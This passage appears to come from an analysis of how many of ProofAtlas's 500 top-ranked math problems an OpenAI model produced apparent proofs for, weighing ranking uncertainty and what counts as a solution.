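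Knowledge of the results probably had little effect on the ranks, even though the ProofAtlas edition and the release have the same date, 6 October. The edition marks only six of its 500 entries as having a claimed solution under review, and that number should have been much higher if ProofAtlas had taken the release into account. Judges trained before October also couldn't have used the results unless they had web access. Someone could check by repeating the count with the previous edition, since the site publishes a file of the changes between the two.

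It is harder to tell how many of the 500 problems OpenAI's model attempted. The table gives its success rate for three possible totals, assuming the 90 entries correspond to 90 of the 372 problems.

| Top-500 problems among the 4,000 | Success rate on those | Success rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18% | 8.1% |
| 300 | 30% | 7.6% |
| 150 | 60% | 7.3% |

In each case, the model did at least twice as well on the highly ranked problems as on the others. That is surprising if we expect important problems to be harder, but it isn't evidence that the ranking is right about importance. Famous problems have a larger literature to build on, and OpenAI may have given them more computing time. They also have more well-known special cases to solve, which would matter if the 90 include partial results.

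Uncertainty about the ranks near 500 affects the count of solved problems much less than the definition of a solution does. On the evenly spaced scale used earlier, about 85 problems were too close to the cutoff to place reliably, roughly 42 on each side. If 18% of them were solved, that would be about eight on each side. In the worst case, all eight from one side would switch places with unsolved problems from the other, and the count would be 82 or 98 instead of 90.

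| What counts | Problems | Share of the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Every match | 90 | 18% |
| Every match, with the worst errors near the cutoff | 82 to 98 | 16–20% |
| Full solutions only, if they are 63% of the matches | about 57 | 11% |
| Results with Lean proofs only, if they are 42% of the matches | about 38 | 8% |

The last two rows assume that the 90 are typical of the whole release, which may not be true. "Apparent proofs" could also already mean full solutions only, in which case the 11% is too low. "18% of the top 500" reasonably describes how many of the listed problems had an apparent proof on 10 October, but it doesn't mean that 18% of the most important problems in mathematics have been solved.

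A ranked list does at least give a fixed total against which to count solutions. Wu said that the release covered almost all the major problems in group theory, but said so after looking at the solutions, which may have affected which problems came to mind. ProofAtlas lists 500 problems, 410 of which weren't among Leech and colleagues' matches. Because the site keeps each edition's ranks, anyone can count the solutions to the same 500 problems again in a year. If the number of full solutions had doubled by then, that would be real progress, even if many of the problems didn't deserve their ranks.

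Bloom's list allows a rough comparison with problems chosen by an expert. By 29 October, 25% of his conjectures had been solved, which is fairly close to ProofAtlas's 18%, so the 18% probably isn't just a result of AI judges favouring problems that AI can solve. But Bloom's figure includes solutions by people and covers more than two months, and his problems come from a much narrower part of mathematics.

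If OpenAI published all 4,000 problems, including the ones its model failed to solve, researchers could ask models trained before October how likely each problem was to be solved. They could then score the forecasts against more than 200 full solutions, instead of the 11 or fewer in the study of geometric analysis.
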